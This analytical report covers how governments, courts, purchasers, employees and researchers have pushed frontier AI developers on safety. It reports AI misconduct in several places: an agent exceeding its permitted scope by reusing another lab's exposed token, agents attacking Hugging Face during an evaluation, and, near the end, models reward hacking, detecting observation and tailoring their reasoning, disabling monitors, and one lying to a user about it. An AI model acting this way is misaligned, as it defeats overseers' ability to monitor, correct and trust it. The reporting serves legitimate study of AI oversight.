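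These repairs count as conduct, and their link to the testing is unusually direct because testers reported a particular flaw and the developer fixed it. OpenAI's own staff might have found the flaw later, in which case CAISI's contribution was the time gained, or possibly an attack prevented. The evidence is weaker because it comes from the companies and agencies involved, all of which benefit from a success. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute both endorsed the companies' accounts and referred readers to them for the details. OpenAI doesn't state how many reports led to no change, and neither company describes a finding that delayed a release, which would have cost far more than a one-day repair.

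Government tests can also go wrong. In a UK AISI evaluation in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to attack a simulated network but took two actions outside it. In one, according to OpenAI, it reused a login token that another lab's agent had left exposed. The agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

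OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who under OpenAI's stated mission are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both officials when it decided to restructure its business to suit investors.

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to prompting by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also faced pressure from others. Elon Musk was suing to stop the restructuring, and ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit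 conversion of ChatGPT maker* reported that ten former employees, backed by three Nobel laureates, had written to both officials. The letter asked the attorneys general to use their power, so any effect it had probably came through them.

A refusal would have been expensive for OpenAI, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Few officials have had such a serious penalty in reserve at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

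In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these, among others:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
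- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes a material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in control of the company or in its mission.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

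OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. This right is stronger than the committee's oversight role under the *Preparedness Framework*. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the contract alone, so it binds OpenAI in a way that the White House Accord does not.

Much of this was already OpenAI's practice. The committee's powers date from September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with how the company already worked. The attorneys general therefore added little to the arrangements of early 2025. They may have achieved more relative to the original plan, under which a committee of the nonprofit might have had nothing left to control.

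Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", since it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company may also be running it. Page Hedley, who organised the former employees' letter, was more positive about the safety terms. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that he saw two "silver linings": the directors' duty to consider only the mission and the committee's power to halt a release.

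For now the conditions are a written rule. They would count as conduct only if the committee used its power, for instance by holding back a model that executives wanted to launch. The Hugging Face attack, less than nine months after the agreement, also showed that the power to halt releases does little about dangers that arise before anyone proposes a release, because the agents did their damage during an internal evaluation. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it can act only on what the company's staff notice and pass on.

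### Families and states go to court

Families who blame a chatbot for a teenager's death or injury can sue under existing law on negligence and defective products. The best-known cases have been against OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters.

| Date | Pressure | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announced new filters and warnings for minors at about the same time |
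| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued Character.AI | Within days, it announced a separate model for teenagers |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide | OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September and launched them on 29 September |
| September and October 2025 | More families sued Character.AI, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it and six other companies | On 29 October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

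The order of events helps to show what led OpenAI to announce the controls. Bonta and Jennings, who were still reviewing the restructuring, sent the company a letter calling the recent deaths "unacceptable". The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) dates the letter to the Thursday of that week, two days after the announcement. The letter can't have caused the announcement, though officials also met OpenAI's lawyers that week and may have raised the subject before the announcement. The parents' suit came first, so it could have been a cause. But OpenAI launched the controls less than five weeks after the suit, which suggests that it may already have been working on them, in which case the suit brought them forward.

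Character.AI gave up much more when it ended open-ended chats for minors, because this removed its main product for a whole group of customers. That is stronger evidence of a change in conduct than a new warning, but its cause is also harder to identify. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and two senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors. The suits helped create the publicity that led officials to act, so courts and legislators may both have influenced the decision.

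These cases concern individual users, and the plaintiffs can point to a specific death or injury. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the suits are better evidence that courts can influence product safeguards than that they can influence testing for biological weapons risks or the security of model weights.

The safeguards didn't end the litigation. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while suppressing internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state against the company. At least eight states had sued over such harms by mid-November, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

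California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to the risks that safety frameworks cover. Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued under California's long-standing rules against unfair or deceptive business practices and public nuisances (conduct that endangers a whole community), so he doesn't have to show that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

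The inquiry has already produced some information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the "80 known incidents" Bonta mentioned are cases in which, according to his complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents during testing. They are not confirmed attacks. Bonta's office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

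Bonta is asking for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, for example by how many people a misleading statement reached. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, but no judge has yet ruled on the allegations.

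### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or directly see how the military used Claude.

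In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

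Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which covers goods essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat the company as both a danger to the country and indispensable to it.

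Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. On 3 March he made the formal determination, and the Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

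The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It got opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
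| Anthropic's constitutional claims | The government unlawfully punished its speech and denied it a fair process | Rejected |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, by two judges to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Just after the sanction, Pentagon officials were still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company they were "very close" to a contract.

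The majority of the Washington judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks amounts to manipulating the product. The judges didn't dispute that Anthropic meant well, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they accepted as evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

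The refusals were probably those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin had also considered. The agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and she found no sign that it was unhappy with how Anthropic had resolved the problem. The evidence is weaker than the ruling suggests, but the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The appeals court's ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

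The sanction did not make Anthropic give up the two limits, even though the company told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had gained more through ordinary bargaining, since Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions before anyone threatened it.

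By refusing, Anthropic also kept a rule despite a large loss, in the same week that it withdrew its pledge to pause. One possible explanation, based on the race model, is that a pause could make Anthropic lose its position among frontier developers, while refusing the Pentagon lost it one large customer. Keeping the limits may also have improved its standing with its staff and other customers, and some employees of rival companies publicly supported it.

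The effect on other developers could be larger. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court brief in which seventeen former officials warned that companies will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for safeguards it dislikes. There would be strong evidence for this prediction if a developer dropped a limit from a defence contract and cited the ruling internally.

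### How far does each instrument depend on the government of the day?

Testing has the best-documented effect of the four, because each fix corresponds to a specific problem that testers found. Character.AI's decision to stop offering open-ended chats to minors was a costlier change, but it is harder to tell how much each cause contributed to it.

| Instrument | Highest grade of evidence | Who has to keep supporting it |
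|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Conduct: repaired and redesigned safeguards | The government that funds the testers, and the developer |
| Charity law | A written rule that a court can enforce | The attorneys general of two states |
| Private lawsuits | Conduct: a product withdrawn from minors | Families, lawyers and judges |
| Purchasing | A written rule, weakened: Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions | The department that is buying |

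Private lawsuits depend least on who is in office. A family can sue regardless of the president's views on AI, though legislators could still limit companies' liability. Suits by states depend on elected officials, but officials from both parties have sued OpenAI (Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat).

The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring should outlast the people who negotiated them, since OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the state's consent. A later attorney general could still neglect the quarterly meetings or decline to go to court. The method would also be hard to repeat with other developers. Bonta and Jennings had this power because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed their cooperation for a deal worth billions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have no such nonprofit to restructure, so the number of developers in the leverage formula is one.

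Government testing in the United States has continued through a change of administration. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their US agreements in 2024, under President Biden. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent under President Trump, who had renamed the institute and given it a greater focus on innovation and security. But a government can close a testing body or change what it tests for, and a developer can withdraw the body's access to its models.

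Purchasing depends most on who is in government, because a new defence secretary can change what the department asks for without consulting anyone outside it. In 2025 CAISI helped Anthropic make Claude's safeguards harder to bypass, and in 2026 the Pentagon, under the same president, argued that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude made it a security risk. Another administration could just as easily refuse to buy from developers who skip outside testing. Lin's ruling restricts how a government may punish a company it disagrees with, but she confirmed that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers.

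## What have employees changed by acting together?

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, though they had no formal say over the contract. Most employees of a frontier developer also have no formal say over when it releases a model or which laws it supports, but they can object or threaten to leave as a group. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 and got their chief executive back, but they were not asking for more caution.

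### Why executives listen to researchers

Frontier developers need the few people who can improve their most advanced models. In 2025 companies offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

Researchers at different companies also know one another. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discuss AI's risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Some have formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the effort, encouraged those who stay in their jobs to ask how they can use the leverage they have by staying.

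When employees act together, two common replies to a protest become less convincing. The first is that rivals would take the contract anyway, which is harder to argue when the rivals' staff are making the same demand. The second is that anyone who resigns can be replaced, but a company can replace one person much more easily than a whole team.

This power should fail when a company expects refusing a demand to cost it little. That cost is roughly the number of employees making the demand, times the chance that each one leaves, times the cost of replacing one of them.

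| Who makes the demand (all figures invented) | People | Chance each leaves | Cost of replacing one | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who are easy to replace | 1,000 | 1% | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Scarce researchers | 30 | 10% | $20 million | $60 million |
| Scarce researchers with large unvested shares | 30 | 2% | $20 million | $12 million |
| Scarce researchers after AI has taken over much of their work | 30 | 10% | $2 million | $6 million |

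If meeting the demand would cost the company $25 million, it should give in only to the scarce researchers in the second row, so a short list of their signatures can matter more than a long list from other employees.

Employees receive unvested shares only if they stay for a set time, which makes leaving expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public within a year, which gave staff a reason to wait. After the sale, employees who already own shares may find it easier to sell them and leave. Some top researchers have also negotiated favourable vesting schedules, so they have less to lose by leaving.

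Automation could reduce employees' power more permanently. By February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its latest model could replace an entry-level researcher. If junior staff become replaceable first, a protest's success will depend more on whether a few senior people join it.

The calculation leaves out embarrassment. It also treats each person's decision as independent, but people are more willing to resign when they expect their colleagues to leave too.

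### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned.

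In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The signers won an end to the contract, but the promise they got was narrower than the one they wanted.

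Google's response counts as a change in conduct because it gave up work it was already doing. The petition is the most likely cause, since it asked for both things that Google then did, and few other groups were pressing the company as hard. But the contract was small by Google's standards, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest affected the military much less than it affected Google.

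Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Nobody outside its management had the power to keep the pledge in place. Staff had used their bargaining power to get the written rule, and to keep it they would have had to be ready to use that power again.

Later protests at Google suggest that the company had become less willing to give in. In April 2024 it fired dozens of workers after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. Failed protests like this one are less well known than Maven, so a list of famous protests makes employees look more powerful than they are.

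### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Neuron Makers' *Five days* gives a day-by-day account of what followed:

1. On 18 November investors led by Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed the board to reverse its decision.
2. On 19 November talks about Altman's return stalled over who would control the board, and the directors appointed a new interim chief executive.
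3. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI lab there. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter calling the board "not capable of overseeing OpenAI".

More than 730 OpenAI employees threatened to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as Catacora (2023) reported in *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI*. That was roughly 95% of the company's staff of about 770. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had pushed for Altman's dismissal days earlier. The staff also wanted the directors to resign, according to a headline from the Monday after the dismissal, listed in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Altman returned five days after the board removed him, and most of the directors left.

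The order of events suggests that the letter mattered. When investors first applied pressure, the directors responded by appointing someone else, and they gave way only after nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave. But investors kept up their pressure throughout, and the staff's threat was credible largely because Microsoft had offered them similar jobs. Employees therefore risked much less than people who resign usually do.

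Many also had a financial reason to sign. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman. Owning shares usually discourages staff from fighting their managers, but here it gave them a reason to side with Altman against the board.

The board had not publicly accused Altman of a particular safety failure, so the revolt was not simply opposition to safety. But it defeated directors who had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. Any later board at OpenAI knows that the staff may not accept such a decision. Trustees or directors with the power to overrule executives on safety therefore depend partly on employees to side with them.

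The result lasted, as Altman was still chief executive in late 2026. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman AI, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Within six months of the revolt, some of the people who cared most about safety had left, including some who might have led a different kind of protest.

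### The letters on military limits

Staff at Google and OpenAI organised again in February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* describes two letters. In one, more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on Gemini models. The other was a public letter, "We will not be divided", which 175 Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI had signed by an early count. The signatories hoped their leaders would "stand together" and continue to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

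Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was working on its own Pentagon contract, with the same safety limits that Anthropic wanted. OpenAI announced an agreement on 27 February, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, a term Anthropic had rejected. It also stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but these relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. Within days, after criticism from inside and outside the company, OpenAI added a more explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. In April, according to press reports, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose.

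The employees' request for solidarity failed, because OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic lost its government business. The employees may have had more effect on the contract's wording. If OpenAI had expected no objections, it would have had less reason to name the two limits or to tighten one of them so quickly. But Altman might have included the limits anyway, to reassure customers and to avoid looking worse than Anthropic. Showing that the letters changed the contract would require drafts from before and after the letters appeared.

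In 2018 Google's staff asked their employer to give up one contract. In 2026 the signers asked two companies to turn down a customer that had just shown how severely it would punish a refusal. Giving in to employees had become riskier for the companies, and far fewer employees had signed, at least at first.

### Pacing the Frontier

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, drew more signatures from more companies, but its demand was less of a burden on employers. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signers from the leading companies at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 within days, according to Willison.

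The signers observed that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter is a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down now. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested this may reflect a tense period with regulators. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

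Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Their support made the letter more newsworthy but also makes it poor evidence that employees can influence their employers, because an executive who wants rivals to slow down too loses nothing by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

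In September, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Employees had been urging executives to pause, especially after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned that week. These statements are closer to what the staff wanted than anything in the letter, but they are only statements. The letter was addressed to the government, and the White House Accord that followed that month covers each company's own controls, with no mechanism for pacing the whole industry.

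The letter's main effect was probably to help employees find one another. Researchers who signed it knew that more than a thousand colleagues shared their worry, which can make the next objection less risky.

### OpenAI changes its politics

The strongest claim that staff have influenced OpenAI concerns the company's lobbying and the political donations of its president, Greg Brockman. In 2025 OpenAI argued against state laws on AI. That year Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) that opposed such laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the group.

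Many employees disliked this. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the OpenAI employees who donated the most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups backing him. Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat him.

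| 2026 | What staff did | What OpenAI or Brockman did |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | | Brockman's second $25 million to the super PAC, due by the end of March, didn't arrive |
| February | | Lehane told staff in a memo that the company would not fund super PACs |
| By May | Objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and questioned Lehane about the super PAC | Dropped that bill and endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits |
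| June | | Published a statement distancing the company from the super PAC, and Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more |
| July | Pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, and signed "Pacing the Frontier" | |
| August and September | Urged executives to slow down | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 and called for mandatory national rules |

"Pacing the Frontier" and the Hugging Face attack both came after OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 and after Brockman's message, so they can't have caused either decision. Any effect employees had on these decisions must have come from their earlier objections, including at a tense meeting with Lehane in May that Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes.

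The evidence is close to conclusive that employees led Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to decide against a second $25m donation to a super PAC. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message he sent to staff in June, in which he said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to donate more "at this time". He had not announced this publicly, so he probably wasn't writing to impress voters or journalists. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the employees with his decision.

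Brockman had a reason to tell his staff what they wanted to hear, though. The second payment was already late by the end of March, so the meeting in May can't explain why he missed the original date. Earlier complaints might explain it, or he may have had doubts of his own. He said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

If the staff did cause the reversal, they stopped Brockman from giving Leading the Future a further $25 million, up to 125 times what employees pledged to the rival group. But Leading the Future kept his first $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October it was spending to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

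The June statement was a smaller victory than it first appeared. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it does not direct the super PAC's activities or have visibility into its operations. Some employees welcomed this, and one planned to show it to congressional staff. But the head of an affiliated group had told Transformer a month earlier that OpenAI was among his funders, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and the super PAC both denied that the company had given any money.

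### Researchers, capabilities or public hostility?

Researchers and other employees at OpenAI told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though the change has several possible causes. A source close to the Trump administration agreed, and complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, so the remark is more useful than their own account, although blaming them may also have been a way to criticise the company's leaders.

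OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that, despite a lot of internal debate, "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its policy. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, likewise cited a new chapter in AI capabilities to justify the call for mandatory national rules. This explanation best fits the timing in September, a month after OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It explains the sudden switch between two Illinois bills that spring less well, and it doesn't explain Brockman's donation at all.

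Capabilities also can't be the whole explanation, because companies with similar models disagree about the same bills. Anthropic is at odds with OpenAI and Google over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

People close to the companies gave Curi a third account, in which executives were adapting to public hostility and, once they saw some regulation as inevitable, tried to make it as favourable as possible. OpenAI's work on Adam's Law, a California law on chatbot safety that Governor Newsom signed in September, fits this account well. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes intense negotiations involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. *OpenAI expands policy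 team amid legislative headwinds* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also hired three people with ties to both parties to work on state policy.

Politicians and campaigners also claim credit for Brockman's reversal. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that "the pressure is working", in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. He meant pressure from progressives who had tried to make the super PAC toxic. The Guardrails Alliance, the rival group that OpenAI's employees funded, credited people both inside and outside the company.

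Andreessen Horowitz is a rough comparison for OpenAI. It faced much the same public mood but has no frontier researchers who might quit, and a group it backs continued to oppose both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. This would be expected if staff pressure, rather than public opinion, changed OpenAI's position. But an investment firm also has no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and no safety record to defend, so public hostility would have affected it less.

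The explanations can also work together, since public hostility made the super PAC embarrassing and employees raised it in meetings that executives could not avoid. On present evidence, employees probably influenced the donation and OpenAI's public break with the super PAC. They may also have led OpenAI to endorse SB 315 sooner, but Illinois might have enacted the bill without OpenAI's support. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that Anthropic also endorsed it before it passed. Messages from that spring would help clarify how much influence employees had, especially if they showed whether OpenAI's policy team had planned to drop the liability bill before employees complained.

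Even if employees won completely on lobbying, safety practice would change only through the laws that followed, and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. By October 2026 OpenAI had also shown limits to its tolerance by dismissing three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

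## What can a single researcher change?

One researcher, or a group of two or three, can develop a method that companies want to use, take a job close to the work on a company's safeguards, or tell the public something the company has kept quiet. They can't threaten a company with mass resignations. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the same few people appear in several of the cases.

### Reading a model's reasoning

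OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. An automated monitor can read the text and flag signs of misbehaviour, which are sometimes explicit. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their training scored them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged developers to keep their models' chains of thought monitorable. Tomek Korbak was then at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Their 39 co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

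The paper explains why the text is informative. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the Transformer, in which information moves up through a stack of layers as the model produces each word. The model can get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing it down and reading it again. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their ordinary sense. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, and a monitor can miss a harmful plan simple enough to need no writing.

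Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this visibility. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from readable English, and rewarding reasoning that looks harmless might teach a model to hide the rest. A new design might also let a model pass its intermediate results along internally. They asked developers to do three things:

1. Develop tests of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning.
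2. Publish the results in system cards.
3. Consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Researchers and companies soon acted on the first request. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed two measures that are easy to run: whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and whether the text leaves out steps. OpenAI published its own tests that December and later released them for others to use. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. OpenAI's staff also used the agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

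The paper was not responsible for all of this. OpenAI's researchers had already caught misbehaving models by reading their reasoning, work the paper cites, so the company would probably have monitored its models anyway. The paper more plausibly influenced what OpenAI measured and reported, although its co-authors at OpenAI might have pushed for that without it.

### Monitoring weakens in OpenAI's newest model

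OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested these recommendations. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of the model's ability to evade oversight. Astra began to detect when researchers were watching and changed its explanations to suit the study. It still had difficulty hiding its reasoning on complex tasks.

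Astra also behaved better by some measures. In one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. But a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models had switched off monitoring systems during a task. In one case, Astra lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

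The cause of the weaker monitoring is disputed. The Information reported on 1 September that Astra used a new technique, which made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but also worried about starting an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", two technical changes it attributed to Astra, would affect oversight.

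In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported a more general problem. They studied two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Silent reasoning was better in models that predicted text better in their initial training, and in models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers called both measures imperfect but concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent.

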